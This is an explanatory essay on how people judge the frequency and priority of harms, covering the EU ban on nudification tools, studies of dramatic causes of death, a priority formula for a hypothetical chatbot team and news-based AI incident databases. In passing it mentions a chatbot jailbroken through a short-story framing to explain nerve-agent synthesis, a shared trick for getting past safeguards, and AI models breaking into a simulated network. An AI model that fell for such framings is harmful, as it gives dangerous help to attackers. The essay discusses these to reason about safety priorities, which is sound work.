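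The ban covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without consent, whether or not the systems were made for that purpose. Companies can't sell a system in the EU without adequate safeguards against producing such material, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban also applies to providers when this material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of their system, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

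The same law postponed the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) describes. Those rules cover less dramatic dangers, such as unfair software for screening job applicants. Legislators therefore acted faster on a vivid harm than on some undramatic ones, as a cascade would lead them to do. But they may also have thought companies needed more time to comply with the more complicated rules.

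### How common the imagery is

Entrevue reports that people have downloaded pornographic deepfake apps hundreds of millions of times, and that Grok contributed to millions of sexually explicit images made without consent. One user can download several apps and make hundreds of images of the same person, so these figures don't show how many people were victims or what share of the public they make up.

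Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December* (2026) repeats a claim from another website, UNILAD Tech, that about 98% of AI pornographic videos online are non-consensual and that about 99% of those target women. The article doesn't name a study. Even if the percentages are right, they don't measure how many such videos exist. In an informational cascade, figures would spread from one website to another like this, but accurate figures spread that way too.

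The closest figure to a base rate comes from a study by Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank. Entrevue reports that the study linked fifty members of the 720-seat European Parliament, or about 7%, to deepfake pornography. Politicians are unusually exposed, so the figure is a poor guide to the risk for a schoolgirl or an office worker. It also comes from a single study in one year, so it can't show whether the harm is growing.

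### Which features of a cascade are present

The case involves a striking event and some famous victims. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, posted about fake pictures of herself in lingerie, which will have made the subject more salient. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, initiated the ban. Sergey Lagodinsky, another Green member, told Entrevue that the European Commission lacked the tools, and perhaps the determination, to deal with the problem. He decided that banning the technology was better than reprimanding platforms. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneur" for people who deliberately work to make a danger more salient, so proposing a law doesn't make either politician one.

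Some of the alarm probably spread because people took others' concern as evidence, since few could check how common the images were. But the victims knew firsthand that the harm was real, and Grok's users could see what it produced. Kuran and Sunstein explicitly exclude from availability cascades cases in which many people notice a serious danger independently.

The evidence for a reputational cascade is weaker. Several specialists criticised the ban in public. According to Attack of the Fanboy, digital rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz argued that requiring victims to be identifiable makes it harder for them to get protection. But she and the other critics wanted stronger or better-designed protection and didn't argue that people had exaggerated the harm. Doubters may have kept quiet for fear of seeming indifferent to abuse, or there may have been few of them.

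A real and growing harm would also produce victims, campaigners, news coverage and new laws. These tools had existed for years when the EU left them out of its first list, so attention may have corrected an earlier mistake. Kuran and Sunstein accept that some cascades do good, such as campaigns that could help people who suffer from second-hand smoke but don't dare to complain.

### Telling a cascade from a growing harm

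The most useful evidence would be a survey that asked a random sample of people every year, in the same words, whether anyone had made such images of them. Many victims never find out, so the survey would miss some cases, but it could still show a trend. If concern rose while the rate stayed flat, that would suggest a cascade. If both rose, the harm could explain the concern, although a cascade might still have exaggerated it. Incident counts taken from the news wouldn't help much because they rise with coverage.

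To test for reputational pressure, researchers could ask legislators or members of the public the same questions openly and in a secret ballot. If people expressed much more concern openly, some of them would be overstating it. To test for informational influence, researchers could tell some participants how many other people were worried and then ask everyone how common the harm is. If those participants gave higher estimates than the others, they would be inferring danger from other people's concern.

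The public's response to new evidence is a less useful test, because Kuran and Sunstein's theory could explain either a sudden loss of interest or decades of worry. They describe beliefs formed in a cascade as fragile, but also say that mass delusions can last indefinitely.

As with the evacuation of Love Canal, if victims become rarer after the ban, some people will say that it worked and others that the danger was never great. Uneven enforcement might help show which explanation is right. UA.News reported that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day, and that Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't yet appointed regulators. The Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta that day what they were doing about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If surveys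 showed the number of victims falling first in countries that enforced the ban early, that would be good evidence that the ban had reduced a real harm.

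## The case that news coverage is skewed but people's judgements are not

In 2023 Pachur, a psychologist at the Technical University of Munich, searched for studies that repeated the 1978 work on causes of death. He screened 816 articles and found only two studies that both collected people's estimates of deaths from the same causes and measured media coverage of those causes. In both, as in 1978, dramatic deaths got more coverage than their numbers justified. But people's estimates favoured dramatic deaths only in the 1978 data. He concluded that the media are biased but that people's minds, at least in this respect, are not.

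Lichtenstein and colleagues based their conclusion on how the causes above and below their curve looked, without testing it statistically. The new evidence also has a weakness, because it doesn't come from a neutral party. Pachur took part in both of the later studies, according to *People don’t overestimate the frequency of dramatic causes of death* (2024), a statement from his university, TUM. He has published his data and code, so anyone can check them.

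### Measuring distortion by rank

Participants in all three studies estimated how many people in their own country die of each cause in a year. There were 74 of them in the United States, 45 in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. Both the estimates and the true figures ranged from almost nothing to hundreds of thousands, so Pachur compared positions in a list instead of raw numbers. He put the causes in order from rarest to most common and gave each one a relative rank:

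(r − 1) / (N − 1)

Here r is the cause's position in the list and N is the number of causes. The rarest cause gets 0, the most common gets 1, and one in the middle gets 0.5. He ranked the causes by actual deaths, by people's estimates and by media coverage. To measure the distortion in people's judgement of a cause, he subtracted its actual rank from its rank in people's estimates. He measured the distortion in coverage the same way, using the cause's media rank.

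Motor vehicle accidents are a simple example from the German figures published by Hertwig and colleagues. They killed about 8,000 Germans a year, which put them 31st of the 41 causes, so their actual rank is 30/40, or 0.75. Participants' median estimate was 13,500 deaths, which put accidents 37th, so their judged rank is 36/40, or 0.90. The distortion is +0.15, which means the judged rank was six places too high.

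Pachur classified causes of death as dramatic or undramatic using the descriptions in the 1978 paper and its companion study. This gave him 22 dramatic causes, such as homicide, tornadoes and most cancers, and 17 undramatic ones, such as diabetes and stroke. He couldn't classify suicide or pregnancy because neither paper described them in those terms. To check his categories, he had 250 Americans rate how dramatic they found each cause, and their ratings mostly agreed.

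One weakness of the categories is that some causes count as dramatic because Lichtenstein and colleagues had listed them as both overestimated and sensational. This makes the 1978 data somewhat more likely to show that people overestimate dramatic causes. But the 250 raters knew nothing about that list, and using their ratings instead of the categories led to the same conclusions.

### Coverage and judgement compared

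Pachur reported his results as Bayes factors, which compare how well two models explain the same data. One model allowed for a difference between dramatic and undramatic causes, and the other did not. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable under the model with a difference, and a factor of 0.1 means they are ten times as probable under the model without one. A factor between about 1/3 and 3 is weak evidence either way. Bayes factors suit this question because they can provide evidence that there is no difference, which an ordinary significance test can't do.

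| Study | Measure of media coverage | Bayes factor for a difference in coverage | Bayes factor for a difference in judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 1978 | Participants' ratings of how often they heard of such deaths in the media | 747 | 8.2 |
| Germany, 2005 | Mentions in German print media | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Switzerland, 2012 | Deaths that participants recalled from news and entertainment | 15,941 | 0.22 |
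| All three | | 2,430 | 0.14 |

Across the three studies, the distortion in media coverage was 0.256 higher for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones, or about ten places on a list of 41 causes. The German figure for coverage looks weak in the table, but it rose to 62 when Pachur used the drama ratings.

The difference in people's judgements was only 0.032, or just over one place, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.093. The Bayes factor of 0.137 means the data were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference as if it did. Even at the top of the interval, the skew in people's judgements would be less than half the best estimate for the skew in coverage.

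The American estimates from 1978 did show the bias, though the evidence for it is only moderate, so Lichtenstein and colleagues had described their own data correctly. Pachur also ruled out more representative media in Germany and Switzerland as the reason later participants did better, because American coverage followed actual deaths at least as closely as coverage in the other two countries.

Two of the three coverage measures relied on participants' own reports, so they bear on a gap in the case for distortion, between what newspapers print and what readers remember. The Swiss participants remembered a disproportionate number of dramatic deaths from the media, but their estimates didn't follow those memories. The woman in Oregon may remember the Kansas tornado and still put tornadoes low on her list, because she knows that newspapers report nearly every tornado death.

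People still estimate deaths inaccurately. The German participants' median estimate for diabetes was 400 deaths a year, when the true figure was about 21,800, so they thought motor vehicle accidents killed far more people than diabetes when the reverse was true. That error seems to fit the bias, but they also underestimated drowning, which is a dramatic death. Their median estimate was 51, and the true figure was 538. They ranked drowning ten places too low and diabetes eight places too low. Errors like these largely cancel out in a comparison of all the dramatic causes with all the undramatic ones, but someone choosing between two particular dangers can still be badly wrong.

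### The wider set of studies

Pachur found eight more datasets, most of them American, in which people had estimated deaths from many of the same causes but nobody had measured media coverage. None gave even moderate evidence that people overestimate dramatic causes, and most gave moderate evidence that they don't.

When Pachur combined all eleven datasets, the result was less clear. The difference between the two categories was 0.051, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.107. With the drama ratings, the effect was small but its interval lay just above zero. The Bayes factors, 0.40 and 0.67, favour no difference but are inconclusive on his own scale. The university's statement that the additional studies confirmed his conclusion is a little too strong. People may well slightly overrate dramatic deaths, but this bias is much smaller than the skew in the news.

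### Deaths among family and friends

All three studies also recorded which causes of death people knew of among their family, friends and acquaintances. Pachur tested whether these deaths or media coverage better predicted people's estimates after allowing for the actual number of deaths. The Bayes factor for a link between estimates and deaths in people's social circles was about 120. For media coverage it was 0.17, which he calls strong evidence against a link, although it is only moderate on his own scale. Coverage predicted estimates in the 1978 data but not in the other two studies.

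People's social circles are a fairly good guide to how common different causes of death are. Relative to how common the deaths were, participants didn't recall more dramatic deaths than undramatic ones among people they knew. Hertwig and colleagues suggested that a death in one's own circle is rare and upsetting enough to remember whether the cause was a plane crash or a heart attack. The deaths people recalled also matched the national ranking of causes somewhat more closely than media coverage did.

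This is still a form of the availability heuristic, but the two camps disagree about which examples people use. Pachur thinks people keep track of where their memories came from and discount those from unreliable sources. That would make people more sophisticated than Tversky and Kahneman's account suggests, but he did not observe this discounting. His data show only which memories correlate with people's estimates.

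### Four ways to judge how common a danger is

Hertwig and colleagues had already compared these explanations in 2005. Two of their candidates were versions of the availability heuristic, in which people judge a risk either by counting cases among their acquaintances or by how easily it comes to mind. In the third, people keep a rough running tally of how often things happen, which is accurate except that it overestimates rare events and underestimates common ones. In the fourth, people know only how common each broad type of danger is, so someone comparing ovarian cancer with lightning relies on knowing that diseases kill more people than natural hazards do.

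The researchers derived a numerical prediction from each candidate. For the first, they asked a separate group to list cases among people they knew. If that group recalled 30 deaths from one cause and 10 from another, they predicted that about 75% of participants would choose the cause with 30 as more common. For fluency, they counted how often German newspapers and magazines had mentioned each cause. They then showed students in Berlin pairs of causes of death, pairs of cancers and pairs of infectious diseases, and asked which in each pair was more common.

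Across 736 pairs in two studies, counting acquaintances missed the actual percentages by an average of 19.8 points, compared with 20.5 for the running tally, 26.6 for fluency and 29.2 for the broad types. In the second study, the researchers tested fluency again by timing how quickly each student recognised the name of a disease, but this didn't make it much more accurate.

Counting acquaintances can explain why most people get certain pairs wrong, which is an advantage over the running tally. Most participants were wrong on 199 of the 736 pairs, and the acquaintance count predicted 162 of these mistakes. A basically accurate tally can't predict any of them. But the acquaintance count also predicted 74 mistakes that most participants didn't make.

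For cancers, however, fluency, measured by how often a cancer appeared in print, predicted students' choices about as well as the cases they knew of, and rather better in the first study. Media coverage may therefore matter for some kinds of danger, and an average over many kinds could hide this effect.

Hertwig and colleagues also argued that many apparent biases are just noise. One example is the flattening in the 1978 estimates, where people overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. The German estimates show the same flattening if one groups them by how common each cause really is, but the pattern reverses if one groups them by how common people *thought* each cause was. Any two measures that agree imperfectly will behave like this, so the flattening needn't reflect anything about memory.

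Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because the two groups in Eugene made such similar errors. Those errors could come mostly from shared gaps in knowledge, such as not realising how many people die of diabetes, rather than from drama or the news.

### Whether vivid information sways people

Research on vividness gives this view some indirect support. Taylor and Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982 and found that vivid information was generally no more persuasive than dull information, which would be surprising if gripping reports easily swayed people's judgement. Kisielius and Sternthal (1986), in *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, agreed that vividness often has no effect on attitudes, but added that it can make them either more or less favourable.

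*Beyond the Obvious* gives a different reading of this literature, citing several experiments in which vivid information weighed disproportionately in people's judgements. Most of this research concerns attitudes rather than judgements of frequency, but the weak results in other studies make it less surprising that a newspaper full of murders might leave readers' ranking of causes of death mostly unchanged.

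### Weak points in the reanalysis

There are only three datasets, and two of them come from overlapping groups of researchers. No reply seems to have been published since 2024, but that may only mean that nobody has tried to collect a fourth dataset.

Pachur also worked with averages for each cause rather than each person's answers. If half the participants ranked tornadoes much too high because they watched a lot of television news, and the other half ranked them much too low, the average would look fine even though everyone was wrong. In the German and Swiss studies, the researchers had checked individual answers and reached similar conclusions, but nobody can do this for the 1978 study because the individual data are no longer available.

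Ranks can also miss errors that matter. If a man believes that homicide kills fifty times as many people as it does but still ranks it correctly, his measured distortion is zero. Pachur calls ranks a conservative measure for this reason. They did detect the bias in the 1978 data. But a chatbot team dividing a budget needs to know whether one harm is twice or a thousand times as common as another, and even an accurate ranking doesn't show that.

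The reanalysis covers only people's judgements of frequency. Pachur allows that the media may affect how worried people are, how risky a technology feels and which problems they want politicians to deal with. The evidence is mixed. He cites one study in which differences between American and Hungarian risk perceptions matched differences in media coverage, and another that followed people over time and found no link.

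The best evidence on worry may come from Italy, where digital television reached different areas at different times and drew viewers away from channels with a lot of crime news. According to *Mass Shootings, Community Mobility, and the Relocation of Economic Activity* (2025), a study of this change found that people who saw less crime news became less concerned about crime. Because the timing depended on the rollout rather than on viewers' preferences, this study comes closer to showing cause and effect than any of the studies of causes of death. Its finding is compatible with Pachur's, since people can worry less about crime without changing their estimates of how common it is.

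### Fear of nuclear war in Italy

Another Italian study is harder to reconcile with this view. Lauriola, Di Cicco and Savadori (2024), in *Apocalypse now or later*, surveyed 397 Italians about nuclear war in March, May and July 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Participants rated how worried they were and, separately, how likely they thought a nuclear world war was. The researchers also counted headlines about the war in 22 Italian news outlets from roughly the two weeks before each survey, and found 921 for March, 355 for May and 127 for July.

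People's estimates of the probability of war fell steadily over the same months. Their worry fell sharply between March and May and then more slowly. The share of frightening words in the headlines followed a similar pattern, roughly halving after March and then staying about the same. Lauriola and colleagues suggest that the amount of coverage affects how probable people think a war is, while its emotional tone affects how afraid they are.

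But official nuclear threats also became less intense between March and July, so a well-informed person who never read newspaper headlines would also have had good reason to lower her estimate. The researchers acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect. They compared trends over time and did not test whether the people who cut back most on news also lowered their estimates the most. Their measure of news watching was probably too unreliable for that test, since answers to its two questions were not very consistent.

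The study can show that participants' estimates changed, but not that they were ever too high, because there is no base rate for nuclear world wars to compare them with. The estimates may have been too high in March or too low in July.

People who follow the news sometimes also make better estimates. *Interplay between social contact and media exposure* (2026) found that Americans who read or watched the news several times a day were less likely than those who rarely did to overestimate how many people of colour live in the United States. Frequent social media users were more likely to overestimate the number. These are correlations too, and people who follow the news may already know more. But they suggest that "the media" may be too broad a category, especially since most of the older evidence comes from newspapers.

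### Dangers that nobody's friends have met

None of these studies concerned AI, and there is some reason to doubt that their results apply to AI harms. People can only judge how common a danger is by counting cases among their acquaintances if they know of some. In the second study by Hertwig and colleagues, which used cancers and infections, this method could decide only 24% of the pairs, because many students couldn't think of anyone they knew who had had either disease. The researchers suggested that people in this position fall back on how familiar a danger seems or on a general sense of how common it is.

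People have little direct experience of many AI harms. Nobody on the chatbot team knows a victim of a chemical attack planned with a chatbot. One member may know somebody who took the wrong dose of a drug, but she is unlikely to know that a chatbot suggested it. If the team members can't think of any cases of either harm, they may judge each by how much they have read about it. Lauriola and colleagues suggest something similar about war, which most Italians also know only from the media.

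On the other hand, people may treat the lack of examples as information. The German participants had surely seen tornadoes on television, but presumably very few knew anyone who had died in one, and their median estimate of zero deaths a year was correct. A team member who reasons this way would conclude that both weapons attacks and medication errors are rare. She might be right about the attacks, but she would be wrong about the errors if they are common and the victims never find out that an error harmed them. She would then underrate an undramatic harm even though the news hadn't misled her.

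People learn of some AI harms from acquaintances. A man whose neighbour lost money to a scammer with a cloned voice knows of a case that no journalist selected. If Pachur is right, people should judge such harms fairly well, as long as their acquaintances resemble the system's users. Software engineers in their thirties may not know many elderly patients who take five drugs a day, so they may be worse at judging harms to those patients.

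Pachur suspects that people discount unreliable examples more easily when they can tell where each one came from. That may be harder inside an organisation. A team member who reads an article about a chatbot and explosives knows where the example came from. After three colleagues have mentioned the same story to her, it may feel more like something that keeps happening to people she knows.

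## The case that priorities should not simply follow frequency

Suppose the chatbot team knew from perfect figures that wrong doses outnumber chemical attacks by half a million to one. The team could still be right to test for weapons first, since a wrong dose may put somebody in bed for a few days, while an attack could kill a thousand people.

The case for this view rests mostly on argument and arithmetic, but also on surveys of how people in the 1970s judged risks and a legal debate that began in 2005. Neither the surveys nor the debate concerns AI, and the chatbot figures below are hypothetical.

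### A simple priority score

One way to compare two harms is to estimate how much damage the developer could prevent in each case:

priority = rate × severity × preventable share

The rate is the number of times the harm happens per year. Severity is the average damage per event, in a unit that works for every harm on the list. The preventable share is the fraction of that damage that changing the AI's behaviour would prevent. In the table, the unit is a day of healthy life, and the attack kills 1,000 people who each lose 15,000 days, or about 41 years.

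| Harm | Events a year | Days lost per event | Preventable share | Days saved a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong dose | 5,000 | 3 | 40% | 6,000 |
| Chemical attack | 0.01 | 15,000,000 | 10% | 15,000 |

An attack happens once a century on these figures, yet preventing attacks saves two and a half times as many days.

The result depends heavily on the preventable share, which is easy to forget when a harm is frightening. The table uses 10% because an attacker might find the same instructions in a library, or might fail for lack of equipment even with the chatbot's help. If the share is 4%, the two harms tie, and below that the medication test should come first. Even an appalling harm may deserve little of a developer's budget if the AI contributes almost nothing to it.

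The preventable share should also account for any harm the change itself causes. A chatbot that refuses every question about doses will never give a wrong dose, but some of the people it turns away will guess or ask a worse source. If enough of them do, the share is negative.

### Dread, fairness and control

If harms are ranked by average deaths per year, one attack a century that kills 1,000 people counts the same as ten people dying separately every year. Many people would disagree, and the psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on the 1978 study of causes of death, argued that they may have good reasons.

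In the late 1970s, Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and students both put nuclear power first, while a group of experts put it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each item caused in a year. The League members and students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk even though, when the researchers asked how many people it killed in a typical year, they gave it the lowest estimate on the list.

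Slovic concluded that the public means more by "risk" than expected deaths. In his later surveys, people's ratings reflected how much they dreaded a hazard, whether it could cause a catastrophe, whether those exposed had any control over it, and whether the people who bore the risk were the ones who benefited. He thought many of these concerns were legitimate and that expert assessments typically left them out.

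Fairness and control seem relevant to the chatbot team's vote. An adult who asks about her own medicine chose to use the chatbot and can check the answer with a pharmacist, while the victims of a chemical attack may never have used a chatbot and can do nothing to protect themselves. It's reasonable to think a developer owes more to people its product endangers without their consent.

But these considerations don't always give dramatic harms priority. A child whose father gives her an adult dose of medicine didn't consent either. A job applicant rejected by a faulty screening program has no control over it, and the employer gets most of the benefit. Her case isn't vivid, and she may never learn of the error. A team that takes Slovic's argument seriously would also have to move some less dramatic harms up its list.

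Dread is harder to defend as a separate reason. Fear is unpleasant, so a hazard that frightens millions does some harm even in years when it kills nobody. But if the fear comes from a mistake, correcting the mistake may be a better remedy than regulating the hazard. Many of Slovic's participants thought nuclear power could kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year. They were right to care about the worst case, but they may have overestimated how bad or how likely it was. A vivid image of a meltdown could have caused either error.

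### What an accident can reveal

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later deaths from cancer. But it led to stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power around the world. Slovic attributed this to the accident's "signal value", meaning what it suggested about future accidents. A train crash that kills dozens of people may change very little, because people already understand how trains crash. A small accident at a reactor or a recombinant DNA laboratory may alarm people much more, because it suggests that nobody fully understands the system.

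The number of victims can be a poor guide to how much an accident matters. Suppose a tester discovers that the chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent if she asks for it as part of a short story. Nobody is hurt, but the same trick may work for every other topic the chatbot is supposed to refuse, so the team has learned that its safeguards may be weak in general. It would learn much less from a single wrong dose that it traced to a misprint in one leaflet.

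Slovic was describing how people react to accidents, and an accident can seem like a sign of wider failure without being one. Its signal value is a good reason to act only if the fault could recur elsewhere. Investigators can often check this, for instance by trying the short-story trick on twenty other forbidden topics.

### How far one event should move an estimate

A recent event can also be a good reason to change an estimate of frequency. How much it should change depends on how much people knew beforehand, and a standard statistical model makes this precise. The model assumes that events happen independently at some constant average rate, which nobody knows exactly. A Gamma distribution describes what people believe about the rate before the new evidence comes in, which statisticians call the prior. Gamma(*a*, *b*) represents about as much knowledge as having seen *a* events in *b*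 years, so the expected rate is *a*/*b*. If *k* more events happen in the next *t* years, the expected rate becomes:

(*a* + *k*) / (*b* + *t*)

Suppose the prior for a new hazard's rate is Gamma(1, 10), which gives an expected rate of 1/10, or 0.10 events a year. If one event happens in the following year, the expected rate rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, so a careful statistician would nearly double the estimate after a single event. If nothing happens that year, the estimate falls only slightly, to 1/11, or about 0.09.

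Suppose the prior for a familiar hazard is Gamma(1000, 10), so people expect 100 events a year. If a bad year has 120 events, the new estimate is 1,120/11, or about 101.8. Newspapers might reasonably report a 20% rise, but someone who now expects 120 events every year has overreacted.

In both examples, the new estimate is ten-elevenths of the old one plus one-eleventh of the latest year's count, so recent evidence gets no more weight when a hazard is new. The new hazard's estimate rises by a much larger proportion because one event is ten times the number people expected, while 120 events is only a fifth more than expected.

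The strength of the prior matters as much as its average. Gamma(10, 100) also gives an expected rate of 0.10, but it represents a century of experience instead of a decade, so one event raises the expected rate only to about 0.11. Two people who start with the same expected rate and see the same event could therefore reasonably disagree about what to expect next, if one was confident in the original figure and the other thought it was little better than a guess.

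A constant rate is a doubtful assumption for software that its developer keeps changing. If the company released a new model in January, ten years of figures from older models may be a poor guide to this year's rate. A team that counted those ten years as only one year's worth of evidence would start the familiar hazard at Gamma(100, 1), and 120 events would raise its estimate to 110. A strong reaction to recent events is more reasonable when there is independent reason to think the hazard has changed.

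### Counting reports instead of events

The model counts events, but people mostly learn about events through reports. If a woman reads ten articles about the same attack and treats each as a separate case, her estimate for the new hazard rises from 0.10 to 11/11, or one attack a year, which is five and a half times what the evidence supports. This mistake is especially easy in an availability cascade, because people repeating news of an attack seldom say where they heard it.

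Real events can also share a single cause. Suppose someone posts a trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards and fifty people use it that week. Counting all fifty incidents makes sense for measuring that week's damage, but it would greatly exaggerate how many such tricks people are likely to find next year.

For harms that people rarely notice, by contrast, a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. Suppose people notice only one in a hundred wrong doses. A year without any reports then provides about as much evidence as a hundredth of a year of complete records, and the Gamma(1, 10) estimate falls only from 0.10 to 0.0999. The model therefore gives little support to a team that changes its priorities whenever a story appears, even though it shows that a single event can deserve a large response.

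### Judging severity by vividness

The priority score doesn't remove the influence of memorable examples either, because they can distort the estimates of severity that go into it. The table above contains this error. For the attack, it uses a death toll close to the worst that most people can imagine, but for the wrong dose, it uses a typical outcome of three days of illness. Both figures should be averages over all cases, including the worst ones.

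If one wrong dose in a thousand is fatal, deaths add an average of 15 days to the damage per event, for a total of 18. The medication test then saves 36,000 days a year and easily beats the weapons test. Most people wouldn't think of those deaths because they rarely hear about them. Few chemical attacks would kill 1,000 people. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, probably the best-known example, killed fewer than 20. If 20 deaths were the average, preventing attacks would save only 300 days a year. A proper average would fall between 20 and 1,000 deaths because it should include a small chance of a far larger attack, but nobody can calculate that chance from records of past attacks.

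A team member who has already decided that weapons should come first can therefore raise the estimated death toll until weapons score highest, perhaps without noticing. But to use the formula she has to write the figure down, so a colleague can ask where it came from, which makes her judgment much easier to question than that of someone who simply says weapons feel more serious.

### Sunstein and Kahan on public fears

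If many people fear something that experts consider minor, a government can treat the fear as an error or as an expression of what people value. Cass Sunstein, who helped develop the theory of availability cascades, defended the first approach in his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*. According to Kahan (2016) in *Key Insight*, Sunstein blamed public conflict over risk on quick, intuitive thinking and wanted to move as much regulation as possible to expert agencies protected from political pressure. Sunstein might put it differently, since Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, is one of his main critics.

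Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected in *Fear of Democracy* that Sunstein had overlooked cultural cognition, people's tendency to form beliefs about risk that reflect and reinforce their view of how society should work. For example, a man who prizes self-reliance may worry most about being unable to defend his family without a gun, while his neighbour, who thinks safety is a shared responsibility, may worry most about the first man's gun. They might still disagree after seeing the number of shootings.

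The critics claimed that this account explains better than Sunstein's why individuals differ so much in what they fear, why experts disagree with each other, and why political fights over risk are so intense. If they are right about experts, handing decisions to an agency only replaces the public's values with those of the agency's staff. The same would be true if a developer left the list of forbidden topics to its own safety researchers.

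Sunstein replied that a democracy should respond to people's values but not to their blunders. In principle, the chatbot team could tell the two apart by showing each member the true figures. A member who then drops the weapons test had misjudged the frequency, while one who still wants it because the victims never agreed to the risk is expressing a value.

Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that cultural worldviews pervade both popular and expert assessments of risk. They argued that a real commitment to democracy rules out simply dismissing the public's perceptions as products of bounded rationality, the limits on people's memory, attention and ability to calculate. If values affect which facts people accept, then showing people the true figures won't clearly show which of their perceptions come from values and which from mistakes.

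In a later experiment that Kahan traces to this debate, he, Slovic and others showed about 1,100 Americans a small table of results that was easy to misread. People who were good with numbers interpreted the table more accurately when it was about a skin cream, but when the same numbers were about a gun-control law, their skill helped mainly if the correct answer suited their politics. This finding is a problem for Sunstein's hope that careful thinking will settle such disputes, although attempts to replicate the experiment have had mixed results.

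The two sides may partly be explaining different things. Cultural cognition explains why people disagree about a danger, but the students and League members in Eugene made nearly the same mistakes about causes of death. No one's view of a good society depends on believing that tornadoes kill more people than asthma, so that belief looks like a plain error, and correcting it wouldn't override anyone's values. Cultural cognition probably matters more for AI harms that already divide people politically, such as hate speech or sexual content, than for wrong doses.

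Kahan and colleagues wrote that when a government regulates a risk, it can appear to endorse one group's idea of a good society over another's, and they called the resulting politics divisive and deeply illiberal. They conceded that the best defence of Sunstein's proposal might be that expert cost-benefit analysis keeps this conflict out of the law by hiding what is at stake. They also admitted that it would be difficult to design procedures that give the public a say and are both rational and respectful of different worldviews.

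## Do catalogues of AI harms follow the news?

Before experts or the public can rank the harms an AI system might cause, somebody has to list them. Some of these lists are harm taxonomies, and others are incident databases, which collect individual cases and sort them under headings. The main public databases follow the news because they consist largely of cases that journalists have reported. It is much less clear whether the taxonomies follow the news too.

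Most of the evidence on these catalogues comes from recent counts of articles and incidents. The experiments on how a list affects its readers are older and better controlled, but none was about AI.

### How people compile the catalogues

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project that began in 2020. Contributors submit news reports, and editors group those about the same event into a single incident. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counts more than 1,200. A harm normally enters the database only if a journalist writes about it and somebody submits the article. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, quotes one of the editors, Daniel Atherton, who accepts that the database misses some cases at both steps.

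The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has automated the collection of AI incidents from the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service sorts more than 150,000 news articles a day into events. Language models then review the events that involve AI and keep those in which an AI system has led to harm (incidents) or plausibly could (hazards). The overview puts the number of entries at about ten a day in one passage and about thirty in another.

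The software adds new articles to an entry for four days. Any later article is likely to start a new entry, so a story that stays in the news for two weeks may be counted as several incidents.

In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,500 entries. Those for 1 December included a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could wipe $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets, and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. Neither had harmed anybody, and the software classified both as hazards. Two other entries seem to describe the same attack on Canadian government networks. One of them also covers a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network, and the software classified the entire entry as an incident. These entries fit the OECD's own description of the system as a "media discourse monitor".

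Taxonomies of AI harms draw on more varied sources. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Weidinger and colleagues based a much-cited taxonomy on a review of the research literature. Abercrombie and colleagues combined a literature review with an analysis of use cases, then tested their categories on publicly reported incidents. Raji and colleagues started from 283 incidents to classify how AI systems fail, and Lee and colleagues started from 321 to build a taxonomy of privacy risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository merges 56 earlier taxonomies, so any influence the news had on those could carry over into it.

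### What AI news covers

If catalogues follow the news, it matters which harms the news reports. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Allaham and co-authors, examined news outlets in 27 countries. Societal risks got the most coverage, followed by risks to legal and other rights. Cognitive risks (14.2%) and content safety (8.3%) came next, although the abstract gives those two in the opposite order. Existential and environmental risks got the least.

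A language model did the sorting, and it wasn't very accurate. It scored 0.60 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, where a perfect score is 1. The top and bottom of the ranking may well be right, but small differences in the middle are unreliable.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, then looked at six countries in more detail. They collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 and had a language model summarise the negative impacts of AI that each article described. This gave them 36,793 impacts from 12,385 articles. The model sorted these into the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy, this time with an F1 score of 0.90. The table covers four of the domains and shows the percentage of each country's articles that mentioned each one. An article could mention more than one domain.

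| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors and misuse | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 | 18.9 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 | 19.5 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 | 18.4 |
| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 | 21.9 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 | 15.4 |

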